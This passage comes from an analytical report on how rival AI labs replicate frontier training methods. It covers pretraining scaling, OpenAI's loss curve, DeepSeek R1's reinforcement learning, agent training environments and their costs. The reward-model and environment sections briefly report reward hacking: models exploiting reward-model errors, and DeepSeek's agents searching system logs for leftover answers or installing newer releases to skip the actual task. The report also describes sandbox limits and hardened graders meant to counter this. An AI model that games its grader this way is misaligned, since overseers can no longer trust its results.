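A does better in the smallest test, but at full scale it would need almost four times the compute to match B. So a team that tests at only one small size would pick the wrong recipe. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives mixture-of-experts designs as an example of a method whose benefit grows with scale.

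Choices about data seem to carry over between model sizes better than this, at least within the published range. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data and found that scores at 7 billion weights correlated at 0.84 with scores at 400 million and at 0.98 with scores at 3 billion. Patel and Han suspect that the pattern breaks down in much larger models, which can absorb more mediocre text and may benefit from it. If so, the best filter in a public study could be too strict for a frontier model, and a follower would find out only by paying for large tests.

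In DataComp-LM, a run takes 26 GPU-hours at the smallest scale and 7,300 at the largest. Repeating 416 experiments would take about 11,000 GPU-hours at the smallest scale and 3 million at the largest, more than twice what it took to train the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model. The leader's most valuable notes are thus probably the ones that list which small-scale results failed to hold up at larger scales. AI may make this work easier for everyone because automated researchers could try changes to the data and measure the results, a point Patel and Han attribute to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

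### A pretraining advance visible only in its result

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of its models since GPT-3.5, but not its pretraining recipe (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that gave it 80% would score 0.22.

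METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability given to the right token grew by about 2% a year at the old rate and grows by about 17% a year at the new one. Under a scaling law like the one above, each further multiplication of compute lowers the loss by less, so steady growth in compute alone would have slowed the decline.

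Some of the change could come from the measurement. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026, on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase) notes that the company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. That was long before 2026, so it could distort the early part of the record but would not by itself explain the recent drop. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blog's author doubts this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a different training objective or dataset could also move the number without a matching change in ability.

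If the drop is real, outsiders can infer that OpenAI found a way to get gains from pretraining again, and roughly when. They can't tell how, because many explanations fit a single loss figure per model. In the invented example, a fall from 0.32 to 0.28 could mean that the developer switched to recipe B, or that it kept recipe A and used nearly four times the compute. OpenAI's chart doesn't show training compute, which Raschka would have liked to see. He also mentions the share of code in the training mixture as a plausible source of gains. Since the test consists of code, a larger share would probably lower this loss more than the loss on other text.

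In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. This fits a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, brought together two years of research. However, gw inferred this account from public hints and presents it as a baseline that other explanations should have to improve on.

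Data on the compute used for each model would help to separate the explanations. So would a test that Davidson proposes for measuring progress in methods, in which a company trains a model with its newest methods but only the previous year's compute. The more of the gain that remained, the more of it would be due to better methods rather than scale.

The loss record also covers only the first training stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point about what loss omits in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also includes Anthropic's own falling loss curve.

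Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. A competitor can infer from them that more work on pretraining is likely to be worthwhile, but not which experiments it can skip. How much there is to copy depends on what caused the improvement. If gw is right, OpenAI mostly repaired its own stalled programme, and a rival that never stalled has little to learn from it. If OpenAI instead found a new method, rivals have to find it too, and the published curve won't help them identify it.

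## Post-training methods and the attempt to infer them from outputs

OpenAI's published loss curve showed rivals that pretraining had improved, but not how. Two years earlier, in September 2024, the company had similarly described the general idea behind o1 when it released the model but kept the method secret. Outside researchers guessed that o1 depended on an elaborate search through possible solutions. About four months after the release, the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched o1's score on a hard mathematics exam with a simpler method.

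### The usual sequence

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. For its reasoning model, R1, DeepSeek used about 805,000 examples totaling 4.3 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion in pretraining. According to the supplement to the paper's *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, most of the examples came from an earlier version of the model. It answered each question several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers.

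In preference training, people or a model compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer would win. Training then pushes the main model towards answers the reward model scores highly. DeepSeek had its DeepSeek-V3 model judge each pair four times and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of winning and losing answers so the reward model would not learn to judge by length. Even so, the main model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In one DeepSeek run, the reward kept rising while the score on programming-contest problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

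RL on checkable problems does not need a reward model, because a program can compare a maths answer with the known one or run the model's code against tests. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness is hard to determine.

Developers can also alternate these stages, as DeepSeek did. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for each stage of R1 and for R1-Zero, an experimental model trained with RL alone. AIME is a US mathematics exam for strong high-school students.

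| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | User-style requests (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| R1 after RL on checkable problems | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 after 805,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 after RL that included preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero was good at maths, but its outputs were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Training on the first set of examples made R1 far more usable but left it 19 points behind R1-Zero in maths, and later training stages closed that gap. Someone testing the finished R1 would see only its final performance, not these intermediate results.

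### How the RL step works

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the model's attempts at a question with one another.

1. The model writes 16 attempts at the same question, each up to 32,768 tokens long.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus credit for the required layout.
3. The program works out each attempt's advantage, which is (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.
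4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. A limit called the clip ratio restricts how far one round of training can push.
5. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is nearly 4. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Good training questions therefore have to be hard for the model but not too hard for it to solve.

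Choosing questions for reinforcement learning (RL) takes work that published question counts don't show. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, discusses Alibaba's report that it used fewer than 4,000 questions in one RL stage for its Qwen model. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still solvable, and the set had to cover many subjects. To find them, Alibaba had to filter a large pool and run the model on it repeatedly. It did not disclose how many questions it used in a later, broader RL stage.

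### Settings that change the result

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) call RL for language models "more art than science" in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Small choices can decide whether a method appears to work. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second model to forecast the final reward partway through an attempt, and a setting called lambda controls how heavily PPO relies on those forecasts. In DeepSeek's test on maths problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with lambda at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but came close to GRPO with lambda at 1.0. A team that kept the default could easily have blamed the algorithm for the poor result.

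Number precision is another example. The chips that generate attempts run different software from the chips that train the model, so the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers in the model's last layer, the pass rate that their starting recipe would eventually reach rose from 52% to 61%. In their finished recipe, the fix made little difference to a model with 8 billion weights but helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. A follower that tested the fix only on the smaller model would probably have dropped it. The Chinese developer MiniMax had already published the fix, so the difficulty was knowing when it mattered.

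| Setting | What developers found |
|---|---|
| Clip ratio | DeepSeek calls it crucial: too low a value weakens learning, and too high a value can make training unstable |
| Longest attempt allowed | DeepSeek doubled it late in R1-Zero's training, and scores jumped |
| Batch size | Khatri and colleagues found that small batches can look better early but lose in long runs |
| Size of the pretrained model | RL gave DeepSeek no meaningful gains on its first models, of 7 and 16 billion weights, but worked at 32 billion and above |

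Users can't read any of these values from a model's answers.

### Guessing how o1 worked

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The model solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, against 9% for GPT-4o. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale RL to train the model to reason at length before answering, and that scores rose with more RL and more thinking time. It published a few sample reasoning traces but showed users only summaries, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The announcement did not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems.

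| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 |
| 8 October 2024 | An academic team ends the first stage of its attempt to replicate o1 |
| December 2024 | Another academic team publishes a "roadmap" to o1; DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 and its method |
| Later in 2025 | *Nature* publishes the R1 paper, with its training cost |

Many researchers already knew tree search from the Go program AlphaGo. Tree search explores many possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. In a language model, it pairs naturally with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. OpenAI had also mentioned that o1's AIME score reached 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem, which may have encouraged the idea that o1 used these methods.

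In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) built trees of reasoning steps, scored the steps with a process reward model and turned the trees into long texts that included mistakes and corrections. A model trained on just 327 of these texts scored about 8 points higher on a set of maths problems than one trained conventionally. The team considered this method the most crucial part of o1 that it had decoded, though it was not trying to match o1's performance.

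*Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists six behaviours seen in OpenAI's sample traces, such as splitting a task into parts and correcting an error. It proposes teaching these behaviours through examples or prompts, then using search and detailed rewards to produce better training data. It correctly identifies reinforcement learning as central, which OpenAI had already announced.

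DeepSeek tried process reward models and tree search early on and abandoned both. Its researchers found it hard to define a single "step" in general reasoning and harder to judge whether one was correct. They also concluded that a process reward model would encourage the main model to exploit the reward model's errors. Tree search did poorly because text has far more possible continuations than a board game. When the team limited the branches, the search could get stuck on poor solutions.

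R1-Zero was trained from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 without first seeing example answers, and was rewarded only for correct final answers and proper layout. Over 10,400 training steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. It thus developed much of the self-correction that Zeng and colleagues had planned to teach, without being taught it directly.

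The pretrained model may have contributed, because its training text contained many worked solutions and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment on a small Alibaba maths model released in August 2024, before o1 was released. After RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's post-trained version. RL can evidently produce some of the effect without any text from o1, though the small model stayed far below R1.

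The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 exam, against 79.2% for o1 in DeepSeek's comparison. On the 2025 exam, which came out after R1's training, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. RL on final answers was enough to come close to o1 in maths, but OpenAI may have trained o1 differently. DeepSeek also cautions that the other techniques could still work, despite its own failures with them. The sample traces fitted either explanation, so the outsiders could describe o1's behaviour accurately and still choose a poor way to produce it.

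### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost in the *Nature* supplement, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each NVIDIA H800 chip.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The two training runs together took less than 12 days on 512 chips. That total excludes the pretrained model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also excludes experiments on a model with about 30 billion weights, unsuccessful trials on smaller models, work on tree search and process rewards, and wages, including those of the annotators who rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style and checked the results.

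The figure therefore covers little more than the final run, the smallest item in the earlier example. We can't use it to work out how much less it cost to replicate o1 than to develop it, because OpenAI has not disclosed what o1 cost. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, but its figure for o1 is a guess that assumes a GPT-4o base and little compute for post-training. The comparison is mostly between two pretrained models, so we can learn little from it about how much DeepSeek saved on the reasoning method.

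Developers who came after DeepSeek more clearly saved effort, because they could read that RL on final answers worked, which settings mattered and which approaches to avoid. DeepSeek also released the weights, the code for running the model and a sample of its data, but not the full set of training questions.

### Why R1 and the AlphaFold 2 copy came quickly

The academic reproduction of AlphaFold 2 took a similar time, about seven months, although Epoch AI notes that little information was public. In both cases the followers knew that the goal was reachable and could easily measure their progress without knowing the leader's method. A maths answer is right or wrong, and a predicted protein shape can be compared with one that laboratories have measured.

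DeepSeek also already had much of what it needed. It had developed GRPO and had just finished a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. The model's size mattered a great deal because the same kind of training had failed on smaller ones. Qin and colleagues had seen the same announcement from OpenAI but were working with a model of 7 billion weights.

R1 improved less on tasks that were slow to check. It scored 49.2% on a benchmark of real software repairs, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, while its AIME score was double V3's. Guo and colleagues explain that DeepSeek had not used RL extensively on software tasks because they take so long to evaluate. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines.

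The two successes are weak evidence about copying in general because they are well known only because they worked. A laboratory that spent seven months on tree search and gave up would have had little reason to announce it. The successes do show that a secret method need not delay a follower for long when the follower has a strong starting model and a quick test of success.

### Turning RL skill into written rules

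Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing RL recipes. This is nearly three times the total that DeepSeek disclosed for R1, and on newer chips. They found that a simple curve describes how a model improves with RL compute:

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half its maximum gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, the model has made 50% of the gain at M, 80% at twice M and 94% at four times M. Most choices in the recipe changed only how fast a model approached its maximum gain, but the loss function, number precision and batch size could also change the maximum.

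The researchers fitted this curve to the first half of each run and used it to predict the second. The predictions were accurate, including for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A team can therefore reject a poor recipe before running it in full, and no longer needs an expert to judge which early results to trust. The final recipe, ScaleRL, uses only methods that others had already published, and the combination is now public too. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) continues this work by studying how much compute to use for generating attempts.

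These rules cover only part of frontier practice. Khatri and colleagues worked mostly on maths with a model of 8 billion weights and left tasks that involve many steps and tools to later research. They note that R1-Zero's RL took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, while OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. The leading labs may have met problems at that scale that the public curves don't describe.

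Patel and AJ go further and claim that the leading laboratories' version of PPO is now "materially different" from the public one. They offer no evidence, but the claim is plausible because OpenAI invented PPO and has had years to improve it. However, DeepSeek's lambda test shows that a public version can also look weak because of one badly chosen default. Within the ScaleRL recipe, replacing the newer loss function with an older one left the performance ceiling about the same and slowed learning somewhat. If that holds at larger scale, a private algorithm would mainly save compute, and a follower could make up the difference with more chips.

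Patel and AJ see a larger barrier in reward design, which they call a "dark art". Even for AlphaChip, Google's system for laying out computer chips, engineers needed extensive experiments to decide how to weigh wire length against congestion and density. A leak would reveal such weightings, since they are easy to write down, but a follower with a different goal would have to repeat the experiments.

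### Annotation as the bottleneck

A follower that knows the algorithm and the settings still needs high-quality questions, answers and examples. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly considers these the main gap between Chinese and American developers. The claim comes from a transcript, said to be of his meeting with investors, that circulated online after DeepSeek completed its first outside fundraising in May 2026. The Low Down, a newsletter from Momentum Works, published translated extracts. Liang has not confirmed them, and the translation may contain errors.

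According to the extracts, Liang said that the gap was mainly in high-quality annotation and that the bottleneck was time, because OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier and Chinese companies had worked on it seriously for only about half a year. He said DeepSeek already had enough capital to expand as fast as possible, and that neither money nor chips limited its pace. He expected Chinese developers to handle the problem "fairly well" within a year.

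But in another answer, Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality annotation as American companies, because it costs the same in China, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data. Both answers could be true if money limits how much annotation DeepSeek can buy in the long run, while recruiting and training people limits how fast it can grow now. Investors had just put money into the company, which gave him a reason to describe the gap as temporary.

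If Liang is right about the timing, extra chips would not have closed this gap in 2026, which supports the view that followers need more than compute. But the delay would be only about a year. Unlike tacit skill, annotated data is also something a company can buy, or partly generate with a strong model, once it knows what to ask for. The researchers labelling data at DeepSeek may be learning this, and Liang's forecast period ends in about mid-2027.

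## Training environments for agents and long tasks

DeepSeek's R1 improved far less at repairing software than at maths, where answers are quick to check. Training a model on software work requires RL environments, which developers have to build, whereas most pretraining text was already on the web. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in 2026, describe building these environments as a key bottleneck. If followers can neither copy the leaders' environments nor build good ones, they should lag furthest behind on long tasks.

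### One environment and one attempt

Fixing a bug in an existing program is the classic coding task. The example below is invented, but its parts follow the usual pattern.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A date-handling library as it stood just before its maintainers fixed a leap-year bug, with all the software it needs |
| Instruction | A user's description of the bug |
| Tools | A command line and a file editor |
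| Hidden tests | Three tests that fail because of the bug, and 40 that already pass |
| Score | 1 if all 43 tests pass at the end, otherwise 0 |

The 40 tests that already pass are there to catch a repair that breaks something else. All of this runs inside a sandbox, an isolated machine or part of one. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that runs DeepSeek's sandboxes and the loop that uses them. For the leap-year bug, the loop works as follows.

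1. The training system starts 16 identical sandboxes and gives the model the same instruction in each.
2. The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the output goes back to the model as text. Over dozens of turns the model might search the code, reproduce the error, edit a file and run the tests it can see.
3. When the model stops or runs out of time, the grader runs the hidden tests and records a score.
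4. The system compares the 16 scores, as in DeepSeek's maths training. If two attempts pass, each of them has an advantage of about 2.6, and each failed attempt has one of about −0.4.
5. Training makes the text of the two successful attempts more likely, and the updated model goes on to other tasks.

One score covers the whole attempt, so training also reinforces pointless commands in a successful attempt and discourages sensible ones in a failed attempt. The score gives less information about each step as tasks get longer.

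A single training job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once. One unit of DeepSeek's system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day on nearly 160 machines with ordinary processors, not AI chips. At the unit's peak of about 380,000 sandboxes, each processor core handles about 13. This works because a sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model's next command.

Long attempts also have to survive interruptions, because DeepSeek's scheduler often suspends one training job to make room for another. In earlier versions, an interruption destroyed the program running the agent but not the sandbox, and the system had to restore the attempt from a log of past commands. Starting with its V4.1 models, DeepSeek runs the agent program outside the cluster of AI chips, so a restarted job can reconnect and continue. Any lab trying to catch up can now read about this design and download some of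 the storage software behind it.

### Why good environments are hard to build

Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, as their main worry about quality. A model asked to fix a bug may find the fix on the web, or in the project's later history if the builder forgot to remove it. DeepSeek's agents searched system logs for leftover answers and installed newer releases of a program to find the feature they were supposed to write. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended. DeepSeek therefore also limits which files and network services an agent can reach. One founder told Barber and Denain that a grader needs "many many iterations" before it resists such tricks.

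Tests can also miss differences in quality. Several repairs may pass the same 43 tests even though an experienced engineer would accept only one. Nobody has a simple automatic test for good design.

Tasks must also be the right difficulty, as with DeepSeek's maths questions. Interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Low pass rates make training expensive because the model needs many attempts to get a success. At a 2% pass rate, the chance of no success is 72% in 16 attempts, 27% in 64 and 8% in 128.

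The difficulty of long tasks is harder to adjust. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake on 2% of its steps. It would finish a 20-step task 67% of the time, making it nearly too easy to keep, and a 200-step task of the same kind less than 2% of the time, making it nearly too hard to learn from. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, which reduces this effect. But their pass rates also change during training, so builders have to keep replacing tasks.

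Training agents on office tasks requires working copies of the software that people use. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that most builders produce buggy copies of websites with AI coding tools, resulting in a large number of useless environments. Some companies also make their software harder to copy. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, reports that Google has tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail. Google itself owns the real spreadsheet, email and document software and knows how people use it.

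Management is probably the closest thing to tacit skill here. The founders and researchers interviewed said that experts who can write tasks are fairly easy to find but difficult to supervise, partly because contractors may let a language model do the work. They also thought that heavy users of AI models might judge what makes a useful task better than AI researchers do. A company would have to hire such people to get their judgement.

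Studying a finished agent reveals little about the tasks it was trained on. An agent that repairs the leap-year bug well may have practised on thousands of real repairs, on bugs that another model planted in working code, or on a mixture with a lot of office work. All three could produce an agent that reproduces the error first and runs the tests before it stops. Outsiders can more easily learn the broad subjects of the training tasks. The news site The Information reported that Anthropic and OpenAI train models to use Salesforce's customer records, Zendesk's support software and Cerner's health records. A follower then knows which products to imitate, but still has to write the tasks, set their difficulty and make the graders hard to cheat.

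### Prices and suppliers

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. The prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews, except the price of the simple website copy, which comes from SemiAnalysis.

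| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely, $20,000 for complex software work |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a vendor | Often hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars per quarter |

Exclusive rights to a training environment cost four to five times as much as a copy that the vendor may also sell to others. A follower that buys a non-exclusive copy therefore pays 75–80% less than a leader that bought exclusive rights to an environment of the same quality. This saving applies only to environments that vendors are free to sell.

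Estimates of how much the leading labs spend on environments differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. That would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that RL training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, so training on all of them would cost another $1.2 billion. A cheap but faulty task can therefore waste more money on compute than it saves on the purchase price.

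Actual purchases seem to have been smaller. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and projected three- to fivefold growth into 2026, which would bring it to a few hundred million dollars at most. Lambert had heard similar totals for the leading American companies, along with prices above $10 million for single environments. The $1 billion may have been an upper limit Anthropic considered, or it may have covered more than Wing VC counted. According to the news site ForkLog, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, but those sums include payments to human experts.

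Sales of training environments have grown quickly. Fleet, a two-year-old vendor, went from $1 million in annualised revenue to more than $60 million within months, according to The Information, and was negotiating a valuation of about $750 million. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists Wing VC among the company's investors, along with insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Wing VC therefore stands to gain if the market grows, which makes its low estimate of Anthropic's spending more credible.

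Even $1 billion is small compared with spending on compute. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. A well-funded follower could afford a useful number of tasks if it could find good ones.

Know-how can also spread through vendors. Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer and sometimes advises it on how to build environments, according to Kourabi and Patel. Exclusive contracts can stop the vendor from reselling a particular environment, but its staff keep what they learned. Laboratories have responded partly by building more environments themselves, and Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential among the reasons.

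### How followers obtain environments

Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reports that they found the local data industry's quality poor and often preferred to build environments in-house. Researchers spent a lot of their own time on this work, and large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba could also use in-house labelling teams. Similarly, Liang reportedly said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data.

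Kourabi and Patel instead believe that Surge, an American company, sold environments to Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. They think access to these environments played a huge part in the improvement of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they cite no contract or figure. Both accounts could be true if the laboratories bought some environments and built the rest, but they lead to different conclusions about know-how. A follower that buys from the leader's suppliers gains some of the leader's experience with the product, while one that builds its own environments has to learn from its own mistakes.

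Followers have also automated much of the work, first by mining GitHub, where programmers share code. Kourabi and Patel explain the method through SWE-rebench, a public collection of tasks. Its developers started with 450,000 proposed changes to about 30,000 projects and kept those that solved a described problem and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each project. The developers then ran the tests before and after the human repair and kept a task only if the repair made failing tests pass without breaking others. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. SWE-smith, another public method, gets more tasks from each project by planting bugs in working code.

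DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At vendors' usual prices, these would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Moonshot can run more than 10,000 environments at once, which lets it use large collections of this kind. These counts don't measure quality, and tasks taken from public code may overlap with the model's pretraining data.

DeepSeek has since handed most of the construction to its own models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a model released in September, describes how agents build coding tasks. One agent decides whether a project can run in a sandbox and whether a program can check the result, then chooses a starting point and writes the criteria for success. A second agent installs the software and deletes any traces of the solution. Several others attempt the task, and an inspector checks their attempts for errors and ways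 to cheat. A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds, adjusts criteria that are too easy or too hard, and returns the task for another check. DeepSeek also trains the model to build better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness.

To train its models for office work, DeepSeek asks its staff and outside partners to use them and send back records of that use. It builds imitations of the business software in those records and recreates the situations in which the model failed. This method depends on having users. Kourabi and Patel make the same point about Cursor and Windsurf, which sell coding tools and trained competitive models on their users' data without the resources of a large laboratory.

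DeepSeek used standard post-training algorithms for V4.1-Flash and credits "essentially all" of the post-training gains to the scale, variety and checkability of its tasks. This supports the view that the valuable knowledge lies in the tasks, where rivals cannot see it. But DeepSeek acquired much of that knowledge on its own, then published an outline of how it produces the tasks. It also released the model's weights, so followers may be able to gain some of the skill of building tasks by downloading the model.

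The leaders' products probably help followers too. Lambert found that Chinese researchers all mentioned building software with Claude, which Anthropic does not officially offer in China. Much of the work in making an environment is ordinary programming, so a leader's coding agent should lower a follower's costs.

A follower that lacks a large RL system can save successful attempts and train on them as examples. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories tend to prefer this because large-scale RL is hard to set up. The examples could also come from a rival's agent. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. They believe the share was even lower for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch, so low shares aren't limited to followers. By the spring, according to the newsletter Interconnected,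 some Chinese laboratories gave equal compute to pretraining and post-training, and three times as much to research.

A shortage of the best chips should delay followers less in agent training than in pretraining, because most of the work in agent training is running the model to generate attempts. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one advanced NVIDIA chip does the work of three to five Huawei chips when running models and eight to ten when training a frontier model.

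### The V4-Flash update

Two versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash model, a preview released in April 2026 and an update released on 31 July, come close to a controlled experiment on what post-training alone can add. They have the same architecture and size, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute the update's gains to additional post-training. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4 Flash API into public beta* (2026) gives the update a score of 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks. noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* puts the improvement over the preview at 20.9 points. The model's failure rate on the benchmark thus fell from 38% to 17% in 14 weeks.

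The updated model also beat the preview of V4-Pro on the benchmarks in Microsoft's catalogue page *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, although V4-Pro has more than five times as many weights and uses almost four times as many for each token. Better post-training therefore more than made up for a much smaller pretrained model, at least when the larger one had received less post-training. OpenAI had progressed in a similar way, building o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same GPT-4o base, according to Kourabi and Patel.

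We cannot tell from the update how much of the gain came from new environments and how much from other training data. But DeepSeek more than halved its failures on this benchmark in about the time Epoch AI assumes one frontier training run takes, which makes it hard to argue that follower laboratories need years to learn agent training.

### Do followers lag most on long tasks?

The V4.1-Flash report finds DeepSeek's September model on par with the best closed models of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the software-engineering benchmark DeepSWE, and AutomationBench, a test of automated workflows. The model still trails them on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose scientific tasks need expert knowledge, and on work with images. On maths and programming contests, which consist of short questions, the report finds it about equal to the best open models. These results suggest that DeepSeek's largest gaps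 come more from subject matter than from task length.

That pattern partly reflects how developers train their models. Tasks with a sandbox and an automatic grader have the same form as the environments that DeepSeek mass-produces, so its model should do well on them. The leaders might have a larger advantage on projects that take a team several weeks and have no clear test of success. DeepSeek claims that its model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, but this doesn't settle the question because the result depends on which tasks a developer counts.

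DeepSeek's scores on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which includes extremely long tasks, kept rising as it extended the amount of text the model could hold during training to a million tokens. An agent that can't see its earlier commands and their results will lose track of a long job, even if it does each step well. DeepSeek published the design that makes such long histories practical.

Followers also differ a good deal from one another, so a single figure for how far Chinese models lag on long work would hide the spread between them. GDPval-AA v2 compares models' work on tasks from finance, law, healthcare and other professions, and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports 1,685 points for Kimi K3, 1,558 for the updated V4-Flash and 1,508 for GLM-5.2. At those ratings, Kimi K3's work would win about two-thirds of comparisons with V4-Flash and almost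 three-quarters of those with GLM-5.2.

DeepSeek's pretrained models, tested before any post-training, give a clue to the gap in scientific tasks.

| | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the main network | 284 billion | 552 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 68.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 56.8 | 60.6 | 59.2 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 30.1 | 42.3 | 55.2 |

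V4.1-Flash matches the much larger V4-Pro on exam questions and programming but recalls far fewer facts. A model may fail a chemistry or biology task because it doesn't know a particular fact, and practice at using tools does little to teach it that fact. If this explains the gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0, closing it would take a larger model or more pretraining, both of which need chips.

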